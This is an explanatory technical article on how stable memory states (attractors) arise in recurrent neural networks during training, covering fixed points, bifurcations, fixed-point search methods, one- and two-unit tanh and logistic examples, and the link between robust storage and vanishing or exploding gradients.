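# How attractors for memory form during training of recurrent networks

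## Background: memory as a stable state of a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time. At each time step, it computes a new hidden state, a vector of numbers, from the previous hidden state and the current input. Anything the network retains about earlier inputs must be stored in this vector. One way to retain a discrete fact, such as which of ten digits appeared in an image, is for the hidden state to settle at a value that stays the same from step to step, with a different value for each digit. In dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a state changes under a fixed rule, such a value is a stable fixed point, the simplest kind of attractor.

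A recurrent network's initial weights seldom give it the attractors that a task needs. In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) describe this as one of the main obstacles to training, because learning has to pass through other arrangements of attractors, some of them complicated, before it reaches a useful one. How useful attractors form matters to machine learning because recurrent networks are hard to train on tasks with long delays. It also matters to neuroscientists, who use trained networks as models of short-term memory.

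### The network as a dynamical system

The update rule of a recurrent network has the general form

h(t+1) = f(h(t), u(t); θ)

where h(t) is the hidden state at time step t, u(t) is the input and θ stands for all the weights and biases. A second function reads the output from the hidden state. Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*, point out that this form covers the plain recurrent network as well as the LSTM and the GRU, two designs with gates that control how much of the old state survives each update.

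When the input u changes over time, so does the rule that updates the network's state h. If u and the parameters θ are constant, the network applies the same map, h → F(h), at every time step. One can then study where this map leads from any starting state.

A network's fixed points can depend on the constant input chosen for the analysis. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, set the input to zero for tasks with brief input pulses because they wanted to know what the network did between pulses. For a network that produced sine waves at a frequency set by a steady input, they kept that input on, and the fixed points they found did not exist without it. Holding the input constant is also a simplification, because the input varies during a real trial. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, handle this by splitting each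 update into an input-free map and a displacement caused by the input. The displacement can push the state from one region to another, and the map then determines where the state heads.

Much of the neuroscience work, including Sussillo and Barak's, uses a continuous-time version in which the equation gives the rate of change of h instead of its next value. A fixed point is then a state at which this rate is zero. The other definitions carry over with small adjustments.

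### Fixed points, attractors and basins

A fixed point is a state h\* with h\* = F(h\*). Whether the network stays near it depends on whether a small displacement δ grows or shrinks. After one time step, the displacement is approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the present one. The eigenvalues of J at the fixed point are its multipliers. *Bifurcations of Maps* (Meijer, 2019) gives the rule that the fixed point is stable if every multiplier has size below 1. A displacement along a direction with multiplier 0.9 halves in about seven time steps. At 0.99 it takes about 69, and at 1.1 the displacement doubles in a little over seven. A fixed point with some multipliers of size below 1 and others above 1 is a saddle, which nearby states approach along some directions and move away from along others.

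Ribeiro and colleagues define an attractor more broadly, as a set of states with three properties. A network that starts in the set stays there, all states in some neighbourhood of the set converge to it, and no smaller part of the set has both these properties. This definition includes cycles, closed curves and chaotic sets as well as stable fixed points. The states that converge to a given attractor form its basin of attraction, and if a network has several attractors, their basins divide its state space.

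An attractor can hold a memory despite noise. Suppose a network has two stable fixed points, and an input pulse leaves the hidden state in the basin of one of them. Noise nudges the state at every time step, but the network's update map shrinks each nudge before the next arrives. If the multiplier along some direction is 0.9 and no single nudge exceeds ε, the accumulated error near the fixed point stays below 10ε however long the delay lasts. The network loses the memory only if a disturbance pushes the state out of the basin. The drawback is that differences between states in the same basin also fade, so after a while the state indicates only which basin it is in.

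A transient is a state that has not yet settled on an attractor. Its exact position can also carry information, but that information degrades over time. If the map shrinks differences, two trajectories that start at different points in the same basin converge until noise hides the difference between them. If the map preserves differences exactly, with a multiplier of 1, it also preserves errors, which accumulate.

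Ribeiro and colleagues call a network contractive if it shrinks the distance between any two states. They point out that under constant input, such a network has exactly one fixed point and every trajectory converges to it, so no information about the starting state survives. Storing even one bit indefinitely requires two attractors, so a network that does this can't be contractive. Training often starts with small recurrent weights, which tend to make the network contractive. Pascanu and colleagues similarly note that penalties that keep the weights small confine the network to a single attractor at the origin, where any information dies out exponentially fast.

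A network can hold a useful memory without a true fixed point. The speed of a network at a state h is the distance it moves in one time step, ‖F(h) − h‖, which is zero at a fixed point. *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) defines a slow point as a state where the speed has a local minimum above zero. The hidden state eventually drifts away from a slow point, but if the drift takes longer than the trial, the network performs as though the point were fixed. Sussillo and Barak found an example in a 100-unit network that had to output the average of the last two input pulses. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet, and position on the sheet encoded the two stored values. They found only two true fixed points. The drift along the sheet became visible in 1,000-second simulations, whereas an ordinary trial lasted about 30 seconds.

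### Bifurcations, and the two clocks of training

A bifurcation is a change in the number, type or stability of a system's fixed points or cycles as a parameter varies. If no multiplier of a fixed point equals 1, a small change in the parameters moves the point slightly but cannot remove or split it. Stability changes when a multiplier reaches size 1. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) lists the simplest map for each of the five basic bifurcations that can happen in a discrete-time system when a single parameter varies. In the table, μ is the parameter and the bifurcation happens at μ = 0.

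| Bifurcation | Next value of x | What happens as μ rises through 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node | x + μ − x² | One stable and one unstable fixed point appear together where there were none; in the reverse direction they meet and vanish. |
| Pitchfork | (1 + μ)x − x³ | The fixed point at 0 loses its stability and two new stable fixed points branch off, one on each side. |
| Transcritical | (1 + μ)x − x² | Two fixed points meet and exchange stability, and both survive. |
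| Flip | −(1 + μ)x + x³ | The fixed point at 0 loses its stability and a stable cycle appears, in which the state alternates between two values. |
| Neimark–Sacker | (1 + μ)x − \|x\|²x, rotated by a fixed angle, with x a point in the plane | The fixed point at 0 loses its stability and a closed curve appears around it, along which the state circulates. |

The critical multiplier is +1 in the saddle-node, pitchfork and transcritical bifurcations, and −1 in the flip. The flip has no counterpart in a one-dimensional continuous-time system, according to UBC's *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 18* (2023). In the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, a pair of complex multipliers reach absolute value 1 together. Networks with ReLU units, whose response has a kink at zero, can undergo further bifurcations, in which a fixed point reaches the border between two regions where the network acts as different linear maps.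 *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) treats these in detail.

For discrete memory, the saddle-node and pitchfork bifurcations matter most because they add stable fixed points. The pitchfork usually depends on a symmetry. For example, in a tanh network without biases or input, reversing the sign of the hidden state reverses the sign of the next one. A saddle-node requires no symmetry and can add an attractor in one part of the state space without moving the existing ones.

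A saddle-node casts a shadow before it happens. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a two-variable continuous-time system:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a),  dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

For negative a, the system has two fixed points, at x₁ = 1/2 ± √(−a), one stable and one a saddle. They merge in a bifurcation at a = 0, and for positive a there are none. The speed still has a local minimum between where the fixed points were, with a value of a/√2, which falls to zero as a approaches the bifurcation. Trajectories converge on the region around this minimum and pass through it slowly. Dinc and colleagues use the name ghost only for slow points of this kind that attract nearby states from every direction except the one along which the state slowly drifts.

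The parameter that matters during training is θ, the weights, which change on a different time scale from the hidden state. Time steps, t, count updates of the hidden state within a trial, while training steps, τ, count updates of the weights. Haviv, Rivkind and Barak (2019) use these symbols in *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, where a trial lasted 20 time steps and the initial training lasted 140,000 training steps. At each value of τ the weights define one map with its own attractors, and the hidden state moves among them as t advances. A bifurcation during training happens when a weight update gives the map a different set of fixed points or cycles. An input pulse that drives the state from one attractor to another within a trial is not a bifurcation in this sense, because the attractors stay the same.

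### How training reaches back in time

The usual way to train a recurrent network is gradient descent with backpropagation through time. The method treats a trial of T time steps as a feedforward network with T layers, all of which share the same weights, and applies the chain rule backwards from the loss. Pascanu and colleagues write the result as a sum over earlier time steps. If E(t) is the loss at time t, then

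∂E(t)/∂θ = Σₖ≤ₜ [∂E(t)/∂h(t)] · [∂h(t)/∂h(k)] · [∂⁺h(k)/∂θ]

The last factor is the immediate effect of the weights on the state at step k, with the state at step k − 1 held constant. The first is the effect of the final state on the loss. Between them stands the factor that links an early event to a late error, and it is a product of Jacobians, one for every time step in between:

∂h(t)/∂h(k) = J(t−1) · J(t−2) · … · J(k)

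In a plain network, each J(i) is the recurrent weight matrix with its columns scaled by the slopes of the units' activation functions at that time step. If the hidden state stays at a fixed point throughout the delay, every J(i) is the same matrix J, and their product is J raised to the power t − k. The multipliers that determine whether the fixed point is stable therefore also determine how the gradient scales with the delay. Over 100 time steps, a multiplier of 0.9 shrinks a derivative to about 0.00003 of its original size, which is the vanishing gradient problem, and a multiplier of 1.1 enlarges it nearly 14,000 times, which is the exploding gradient problem.

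### Three tasks

Researchers study the birth of attractors in tasks simple enough that they know in advance what the network has to store.

In the **delayed classification** task of Haviv and colleagues, the network receives a stream of noisy images that includes a single target from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Later, a trigger arrives on a separate input channel, and the network must output the target's class, out of ten. At all other times it must output a null label. The target and trigger appear at random times within the 20 time steps, more than four steps apart. Training directly on the full task failed because the network ended up giving the null label every time. Training succeeded when the experimenters began with two classes and gradually added the others, or began with short delays and lengthened them.

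The task can also distinguish attractors from transients. A network with ten robust attractors should classify equally well after any delay, while the accuracy of one that relies on transients should eventually fall to chance. When Haviv and colleagues extended the delay to 1,000 time steps, accuracy declined but stayed above chance. After 20 steps the hidden states formed ten separate clouds, one for each class. By 1,000 steps some clouds had collapsed to single points and others had disappeared. A network can thus hold some classes in attractors and lose others, and its accuracy at the delays used in training does not show which classes it will keep.

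In **delayed addition**, the main example in the work of Haputhanthri and colleagues, the network must add two numbers and report the sum at the end of the trial. One input channel carries a stream of random numbers. The other is zero except for two pulses, which mark the numbers to add. The quantity in memory varies continuously, so a handful of isolated attractors could represent it only coarsely. A line or sheet of slow points suits the task better, which makes success at delayed addition weaker evidence about discrete memory than success at classification.

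The **flip-flop** task has the solution that is easiest to understand. In Sussillo and Barak's version, three input channels each emit occasional pulses of +1 or −1. Each of three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two channels, so the network must be able to store any of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs. They trained a network of 1,000 units with FORCE, a learning rule that adjusts the output weights while the output feeds back into the network, and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

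The saddles matter for switching between attractors. As Sussillo and Barak increased the size of an input pulse in small steps, the trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle, until a large enough pulse moved the state to the neighbouring attractor. Both the eight attractors and the saddles between them came from the learning rule rather than from the network's design.

### Finding fixed points by minimising speed

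To count attractors in a trained network, one has to find them first. Running the network forward until it stops moving locates stable fixed points, and running it backward locates points that repel in every direction, but neither procedure finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak's solution, now the standard one, was to search for places where the network is slow. They minimised

q(h) = ½‖F(h)‖²

where F is the rate of change in their continuous-time network. For a discrete-time network the corresponding quantity is ‖F(h) − h‖, which Haviv and colleagues used. The function is zero at fixed points of every kind, stable or not, so ordinary numerical optimisation can find them all in principle.

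The procedure first records the hidden states that the network visits as it performs the task. An optimiser then starts from each of a random sample of these states (600 in the flip-flop study) and descends to a minimum of q. If q there is zero to within numerical tolerance, the candidate counts as a fixed point, and the multipliers of its Jacobian (in continuous time, the signs of the eigenvalues' real parts) show whether it is stable. If q is larger, the candidate is a slow point. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started the same kind of search from 10,000 hidden states that networks passed through while classifying text.

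The method has weaknesses that affect any claim about when an attractor formed. Because q has many local minima, a search can miss fixed points, especially those far from its starting states. Eisenmann and colleagues object that such searches scale poorly to large networks and give only approximate answers. They offer an alternative for ReLU networks that exactly computes the fixed points and cycles it finds. Haputhanthri and colleagues add that numerical minimisation alone cannot fully distinguish a very slow point from a fixed one. The two may look the same during a trial, but telling them apart is essential for deciding whether a bifurcation has happened, because a slow point can form and become slower without changing the number of fixed points.

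A network can acquire attractors in quick succession as it learns. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) describes an 81-unit network of a type designed as an associative memory. At time 6.5 of learning, a pitchfork bifurcation destabilises the state at zero and produces two attractors. A pair of saddle-node bifurcations adds two more at time 22.9, and two further pairs add another four at 35.9. Between these times the weights keep changing, but no new attractors appear. Gradient descent also changes the weights by small amounts, and a small change usually only shifts the existing fixed points. But the number of stable states can change only by whole numbers. How, then, does a gradual change in the weights create a discrete new memory state?

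## How a second stable state appears in networks of one or two units

A network with a single unit already shows how a gradual change in a weight creates a discrete memory state, and its behaviour is simple enough to calculate exactly. Let the unit's state x lie between −1 and 1, and let it update by

x(t+1) = tanh(w x(t) + b)

Here w is the weight on the unit's own previous state and b is a bias. A constant input adds to b, so b can stand for either. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that has slope 1 at zero and flattens towards −1 and 1.

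### One unit without a bias

When b = 0, x = 0 is always a fixed point. Any other fixed points lie where the curve y = tanh(wx) crosses the line y = x. The multiplier at a fixed point is the slope of the curve there, w(1 − x²), which equals w at x = 0.

If w = 0.9, the curve is less steep than the line at zero and never meets it again, so the unit has one fixed point, and every starting state decays to it. If w = 1.1, the curve starts above the line and must cross it as it flattens. By symmetry, it also crosses the line on the negative side.

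| w | Stable states when b = 0 | Multiplier at the stable states | Range of b with two stable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | none |
| 1.1 | about −0.50 and 0.50 | 0.82 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| 2 | about −0.96 and 0.96 | 0.17 | −0.53 to 0.53 |

At w = 1, a pitchfork bifurcation replaces the single stable state with two. For w just above 1, these lie at roughly ±√(3(w − 1)). At w = 0.99 the sign of x is eventually lost, while at w = 1.01 it lasts indefinitely without noise. The two states are then only at ±0.17, however, so a little noise could carry x from one to the other. As w increases further, the states gradually move apart and become more resistant to noise.

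### Adding a bias

Any nonzero bias breaks the symmetry that the pitchfork depends on. Suppose b = 0.1 and w rises from 0.9. The original fixed point moves smoothly upwards and stays stable. At w ≈ 1.30, a saddle-node bifurcation creates a stable and an unstable fixed point together near x = −0.48, well away from the original fixed point, which is by then at about 0.82. Training normally adjusts biases as well as weights, so b would be exactly zero as w passed 1 only by coincidence. A unit therefore more typically gains a second stable state through a saddle-node than through a pitchfork.

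At a saddle-node border, the state x must be a fixed point, so x = tanh(wx + b), and its multiplier must equal 1, so w(1 − x²) = 1. The second condition gives x = ±√(1 − 1/w), which has no real solution for positive w below 1. Rearranging the first gives b = artanh(x) − wx, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For w = 2, the positive solution x = 0.707 gives b = 0.881 − 1.414 = −0.533, and the negative solution gives b = +0.533. The unit has two stable states separated by an unstable one when b is between these values, and a single stable state when b is outside them.

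Rehmer and Kroll (2022), in *The effect of the forget gate on bifurcation boundaries and dynamics*, mapped the same unit numerically for weights and biases from −2 to 2. They found one region with a single stable state, one with three fixed points and, at negative weights, one in which the state alternates between two values. They label the point w = 1, b = 0 a fold (saddle-node). But the fixed point at zero exists both below and above w = 1, so the bifurcation there is a pitchfork.

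The two borders produce hysteresis, meaning that the state depends on the direction from which b reached its present value. With w = 2 and b = −1, the only fixed point is near −0.995. As b rises slowly, x stays negative until b reaches 0.533, where x is −0.707. There the stable state merges with the unstable one and both vanish, so x moves to the only fixed point left, at 0.987. If b then falls slowly, x stays positive until b reaches −0.533.

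Hysteresis lets the unit store one bit. Suppose b = 0, w = 2 and the unit rests at −0.958. An input of 0.5 cannot flip it, however long it lasts, because the negative stable state still exists at b = 0.5. An input of 0.6 removes that state, but x then moves slowly through the region where the fixed points used to be and takes 12 time steps to cross zero. If the input ends sooner, x returns to −0.958. To flip the unit in a single time step, the input has to exceed 1.915. If x is positive when the input ends, it settles at 0.958 and stays there.

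Gates do not move these borders. Rehmer and Kroll studied a reduced LSTM that keeps only the forget gate, which blends the old state with the new one:

x(t+1) = z x(t) + (1 − z) tanh(w x(t) + b)

The gate value z lies between 0 and 1. At a fixed point this equation reduces to x = tanh(wx + b), the same condition as for the plain unit, and the multiplier reaches 1 at the same values of w and b. But the gate slows the dynamics. With w = 0.9, b = 0 and z = 0.9, the multiplier at zero is 0.99 instead of 0.9. The gate also shifts the border at which the state begins to alternate. Rehmer and Kroll show that for b = 0 this border moves from w = −1 to w = −(1 + z)/(1 − z), which is −19 for z = 0.9. They conclude that forget gates push bifurcations away from the weights at which training usually starts, which is true of the alternation border but not of the pitchfork and saddle-node borders, where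 memory states appear.

### When training crosses a border

In the 1991 thesis *A Study of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Doya recognised that such borders are a problem for gradient descent. The method relies on small changes in the weights producing small changes in the error, but at a saddle-node the output can jump, and the error with it. Doya's networks, which learned to generate waveforms, sometimes showed sudden rises in error during training. Doya connects these to bifurcations, although an error curve alone cannot confirm the cause.

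Doya argued that training cannot avoid bifurcations on many important tasks. Small initial weights give the network a single equilibrium, so if the task requires several stable states, the weights have to cross a bifurcation border at some point, even though these borders take up no volume in the space of possible weights. Doya warned that in the worst case, learning would never converge.

For networks that had to store several oscillations, Doya partly avoided the problem by setting the initial weights with a formula from associative memory models. This gave each pattern its own stable state before training, so gradient learning only had to turn each state into an oscillation. A network with 20 hidden units stored two waveforms this way, and one with 50 stored three. Learning alone also produced two separate cycles in a smaller network, with six hidden and three output units, that Doya trained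 alternately on two sequences.

The single tanh unit shows how training can fail to converge. Suppose that w is fixed at 2, gradient descent adjusts only b, and the goal is for x to settle at 0.3. Suppose also that the unit keeps its state from one training step to the next. No value of b makes x settle at 0.3, because the multiplier is above 1 for every x between −0.707 and 0.707, so any fixed point in that range is unstable. If x starts at −0.958, which is too low, gradient descent raises b. When b rises above 0.533, x jumps to 0.987, which is too high, so gradient descent lowers b. When b falls below −0.533, x drops to −0.987. If the training steps are small, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

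If w can change too, gradient descent reduces it on both halves of the cycle, which narrows the gap between the stable states. The unit can reach a target of 0.3 once w is below about 1.1, but by then two stable states coexist only for biases within about 0.02 of zero, so the unit has lost nearly all its capacity for memory. A task that requires a discrete memory would not normally set such a target, because it needs two well-separated states, such as −0.9 and 0.9, and both are available at w = 2. The gap therefore doesn't prevent the unit from storing a bit. The crossing is the harder part, because the settled state can change abruptly there.

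Being near a saddle-node bifurcation can also be useful, because it lets a self-exciting unit both hold its contents and change them quickly, as a working memory must. Nakahara and Doya (1998) proposed this mechanism in *Near Saddle-Node Bifurcation Behavior as Dynamics in Working Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior*. They then found it in networks they had optimised for a working-memory task by evolutionary programming, a search method based on variation and selection. The mechanism can therefore arise without gradient descent.

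### Two units and finite-state machines

A network with two units can store more than two states, and these can represent the states of a finite-state machine. Such a machine is an abstract device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to the symbols it reads. If a symbol leaves the machine in the same state, that state has a loop. To imitate the loop, the network must stay in the corresponding state however many times that symbol arrives.

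In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tino, Horne and colleagues examined how trained networks imitate finite state machines. In their networks the inputs multiply the hidden states, so each symbol selects its own weight matrix and therefore its own map. This let them hold one symbol constant and look for the attractors of its map. Wherever a network imitated the machine exactly, each loop (a symbol that leaves the machine in the same state) had an attracting fixed point. These points were usually near a corner of the state space, where the units are almost fully on or off. If a symbol instead took the machine through a cycle of several states, the network had an attracting cycle of the same length.

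For a network to imitate the machine exactly, the hidden states that represent the looped state must stay within their own region when the symbol repeats, but this does not by itself require an attractor. Tino and colleagues proved that an attracting fixed point exists under further conditions, including large enough weights. They also cite a separate proof by Mike Casey that a loop in the machine does imply an attractor if the network has to work despite noise.

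They then followed the attractors through training. The machine had four states, A to D. The symbol b moved it from A to B to C to D, where it stayed, and the symbol a left its state unchanged. A network with two state units began with one attracting fixed point for the symbol a. It gained a second at about epoch 59 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and a third at about epoch 139. The third merged with a saddle and disappeared at about epoch 512, so training can destroy a stable state hundreds of epochs after creating it.

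The finished network had attractors for A and D but none for B and C, yet it gave the right answer on every training string. These strings contained at most five consecutive a's, and the hidden state could stay near the saddle between the two attractors for that long. On longer runs of a's, the state drifted away and the outputs became wrong. A network with three state units gained new attractors in three epochs, ended with one for each of the four loops, and generalised correctly to longer strings.

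In Tino, Horne and Giles (1995), in *Fixed Points in Two-Neuron Discrete Time Recurrent Networks*, the analysis covers two units with states x and y between 0 and 1:

x(t+1) = g(a x(t) + b y(t) + t₁)
y(t+1) = g(c x(t) + d y(t) + t₂)

Here g is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The weights a and d connect each unit to itself, b and c connect the units to each other, and t₁ and t₂ are biases. States where x does not change form one curve in the plane, and states where y does not change form another. The fixed points are where the curves cross.

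The steepest slope of the logistic function is 1/4, so a unit's curve develops an S-shaped bend once its self-weight exceeds 4. As the self-weight increases further, the bend can grow until it touches the other curve and then cuts through it, which adds two fixed points, one attracting and one a saddle. In the example the researchers drew, the number of fixed points rose from three to five. This is the saddle-node bifurcation again, shown graphically. The later journal article, *Attractive Periodic Sets in Discrete-Time Recurrent Networks* (2001), includes a proof that new attracting fixed points arise through this bifurcation whenever both units excite themselves and either excite each other or inhibit each other.

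The 1995 report also proves where the stable states can lie. If b and c have the same sign, every attracting fixed point satisfies x(1 − x) < 1/|a| and y(1 − y) < 1/|d|. With a = d = 8, for instance, each unit's state must be below 0.146 or above 0.854, so the stable states can lie only near the four corners of the square. The same limit applies to the single tanh unit. A logistic self-weight of 8 corresponds to a tanh self-weight of w = 2, and tanh states of −0.707 and 0.707 correspond to logistic states of 0.146 and 0.854.

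### A solution that lies beside a border

Some tasks require the weights to stop near a border instead of crossing it and moving on. In *Learning to predict a context-free language* (1999), Bodén, Wiles and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The networks had to count the a's to know when the b's would end. No fixed set of memory states can do this for strings of every length. The researchers trained the networks on strings with up to 10 of each symbol and tested them with up to 12. About 20% of the networks succeeded on average, and 60% with the best settings.

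All of the roughly 200 successful networks saved worked the same way. While the a's arrived, one hidden unit oscillated with shrinking swings towards a stable fixed point, and the size of its last swing encoded the number of a's. The other unit then oscillated with growing swings away from an unstable fixed point until it crossed a threshold that marked the end of the string. To fit in enough swings, both units needed negative multipliers, with an absolute value slightly below 1 for the first unit and slightly above 1 for the second. The two units were therefore on opposite sides of a flip bifurcation, which occurs where the multiplier is −1.

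In the traced runs, the weights moved smoothly towards the border and then changed erratically near it. Eventually a large change in a bias and an input weight moved the network out of the useful region, so training could find a solution and then lose it. Around a successful network, the error gradient was highly irregular in both size and direction close to the border, and longer strings made it more irregular.

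The study provides direct evidence that gradient descent can work poorly near a bifurcation, in a network small enough for the border to be known. But the results do not measure how hard it is to form a discrete memory. The counting network has to stay close to the border, while a network that has just gained a stable state through a saddle-node can move away from it, making its memory more robust. The irregular gradients also came from a flip instead of a saddle-node, and from an analysis that treated the two hidden units as if they were independent.

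### Borders in larger networks

The calculation that gave b = ±0.533 extends in principle to any number of units. Haschke and Steil (2004), in *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs*, held the weights constant and looked for the constant inputs at which a tanh network bifurcates. Their method first finds the activation slopes, 1 − x² for each unit, at which one multiplier equals 1. It then converts each slope back into a state and calculates the input that makes that state a fixed point. This gives an exact formula for the border.

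Each slope corresponds to two states, one positive and one negative, so a border in the space of slopes splits into as many as 2ⁿ branches in the space of inputs for a network of n units. That is eight branches for three units and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Haschke and Steil considered it infeasible to compute or draw the full picture beyond three units. *Bifurcations in discrete-time neural networks* (Haschke, 2003) studies larger networks only in selected slices and in cascades, where one group of units drives another but receives nothing back. Cascades are easier because the condition for a bifurcation separates into one condition for each group. If the last unit in the chain has a self-weight above 1, it keeps its own interval of hysteresis, and the units before it only shift that interval.

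Searching a grid of parameter values also quickly becomes impractical as units are added. Rehmer and Kroll surveyed the two-unit tanh network by trying 17 values for each of its four weights and two biases, about 24 million combinations. Around 40% lay outside the region in which a single stable state attracts every starting state. A three-unit network has 12 weights and biases, so the same search would require nearly 600 trillion combinations.

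Part of the small-network analysis also applies to larger networks. At an ordinary saddle-node or pitchfork bifurcation in a network of any size, only one multiplier equals 1. Motion along the corresponding direction follows the same simple equation as in a single unit, while displacements in the other directions shrink or grow much faster. The 81-unit network in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* is an example, since its attractors arose through these two bifurcations. ReLU networks need separate proofs, which Eisenmann and colleagues supply.

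The local equation does not show which of several hundred directions will become critical, where in the state space the new attractor will appear, or how many others will follow. The two-unit proofs show what happens if self-weights grow large enough, but not that training will make them grow. That depends on the gradient while the network still has only one stable state.

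## Gradients inside an attractor and at the point where it is born

A small change in an early state and a small change in a weight have very different effects on a settled network. Once the tanh unit x(t+1) = tanh(w x(t) + b) has settled at an attractor with multiplier m, a small shift in its state shrinks to mᵏ times its original size after k time steps.

A weight, by contrast, acts again at every time step. Let c be the effect of a small change in the weight on the very next state, per unit of change. The latest time step contributes c, the one before it contributes cm, the one before that cm², and the total is

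c(1 + m + m² + …) = c / (1 − m)

This is the rate at which the attractor moves as the weight changes. For the recurrent weight w, c = x(1 − x²). The table gives the values for the positive attractor when b = 0.

| w | Multiplier m | Effect of the state 50 steps earlier, m⁵⁰ | 1/(1 − m) | Effect of w on the attractor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | about 10⁻³⁹ | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.00005 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
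| 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 51 | 8.4 |

At w = 1, where the two stable states are born, m reaches 1. There a small early shift no longer shrinks exponentially, and 1/(1 − m) grows without bound. (In a trial of T time steps the sum has only T terms, so the derivative stays finite.)

The phrase "vanishing gradient" can be misleading here, because the gradient vanishes with respect to early inputs but not with respect to w. At w = 1.1, gradient descent can easily move the positive attractor from 0.50 to 0.55 by adjusting w, but the gradient contains almost no information about the input that sent the state there 50 steps earlier. If the state should have gone to the negative attractor, gradient descent mostly shifts the positive one.

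Before the bifurcation, the gradient can point in the right direction but be too small to help. Suppose the unit has w = 0.9 and b = 0, and its state after T steps should have the same sign as a small starting state x₀. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so x(T) ≈ x₀wᵀ and ∂x(T)/∂w ≈ T x₀ wᵀ⁻¹. This derivative has the same sign as x₀, so gradient descent raises w towards the bifurcation at w = 1 for both positive and negative examples. But the derivative shrinks from 3.9x₀ for a delay of 10 steps to 0.29x₀ for 50 and 0.003x₀ for 100. This helps explain why Haviv and colleagues could train their networks by starting with short delays.

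### Why robust storage makes gradients vanish

The analysis of this decay goes back to Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (Investigations of Dynamic Neural Networks). Hochreiter showed that an error signal sent back through time is multiplied by a product of weights and activation slopes, and that this product falls or rises exponentially with the number of time steps. The units were logistic, with a slope of at most 0.25, and Hochreiter took 0.22 as a typical slope. With weights of about 0.1, as at the start of the thesis's experiments, each step back along a single path shrinks the error about 45-fold.

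Hochreiter proposed two remedies. One was to shorten the input sequence by removing whatever the network could predict. The other was to build memory units through which the error flows back at constant strength, an idea that later became the LSTM.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, connected the decay of gradients to attractors. They wanted a network that could store information for any length of time, resist noise, and be trained in a reasonable time. They argued that a network which stores bits in attractors and meets the first two requirements can't be trained in a reasonable time when delays are long.

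They began with a single tanh unit that had to hold one bit. The first three inputs were adjustable and determined the class, the remaining inputs were random noise, and the final state had to be near 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. In sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the initial recurrent weight was small. They then fixed the recurrent weight at 1.25 and the noise variance at 0.2, and trained only the initial inputs. Success became very rare as the sequences grew longer.

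However, the experiment with the fixed weight doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. At w = 1.25, a single input of 0.89 in the opposite direction flips the settled unit, and the noise produces such an input about once in 40 time steps. Smaller disturbances can also add up. The noise therefore erases the bit more often on longer sequences, regardless of the learning rule.

The theoretical argument is stronger. It covers any network of the form a(t) = M(a(t−1)) + u(t), where a is the state, M is a smooth map and u is the input. Bengio and colleagues consider attractors where every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has size below 1. Each of these attractors has a region around it, within its basin of attraction, where the eigenvalues stay below 1 in size however many times the map is applied. They call a network robustly latched if its state is in this region and the inputs never push the state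 out.

In parts of the basin where the map is expanding, it stretches some small differences, so noise can grow until the state crosses into another basin. Where the map is contracting, sufficiently small disturbances cannot build up. But contraction also shrinks the differences that a learning rule would have to trace back to their source. As t grows, ∂a(t)/∂a(0) provably tends to zero for as long as the network stays robustly latched. This holds for any loss function.

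The weight gradient as a whole can still be nonzero because it is a sum over time steps, but the terms for recent steps are much larger than those for distant ones. The gradient therefore contains little information about weight changes that might have sent the state to a better basin much earlier in the sequence.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-part network. Part A detects an event, and part B has to remember it until the end of the trial. Until B can store anything, A's output barely affects the final error, so A receives almost no training signal. Once B can store the event robustly, the signal for A has the right direction but shrinks rapidly as it travels back through B's attractor.

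They also tried other methods of searching for weights. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, performed well on all three of their test problems but took at least ten times as long as the other methods. Good weights therefore existed, and gradient descent often failed to find them. Annealing also took longer on longer sequences in the one-bit task, which suggests that long delays make the loss harder to search even without gradients. They describe gradient descent as increasingly inefficient for long delays, but not as incapable of learning them. When they trained on short sequences first, their networks quickly reached the right region of weights.

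### Cliffs in the loss and gradient clipping

Gradients vanish when the state settles well inside a basin, and can explode when the state is near the basin's edge. Doya suggested that crossing a bifurcation might cause the explosion. Pascanu and colleagues argue that a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient, because the state may be far from the attractor that appears or disappears.

The tanh unit with w = 2 shows that large gradients and bifurcations can occur separately. At b = 0 the unit has two stable states, and a small change in b does not alter their number. If x starts at 0, however, a slightly positive b sends it to 0.96 and a slightly negative b sends it to −0.96. The derivative of x with respect to b, taken at b = 0, is 1,023 after 10 time steps and about 10¹⁵ after 50. When b rises past 0.533, the negative attractor disappears in a bifurcation, but if x is already positive,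 it changes smoothly and its gradient stays small.

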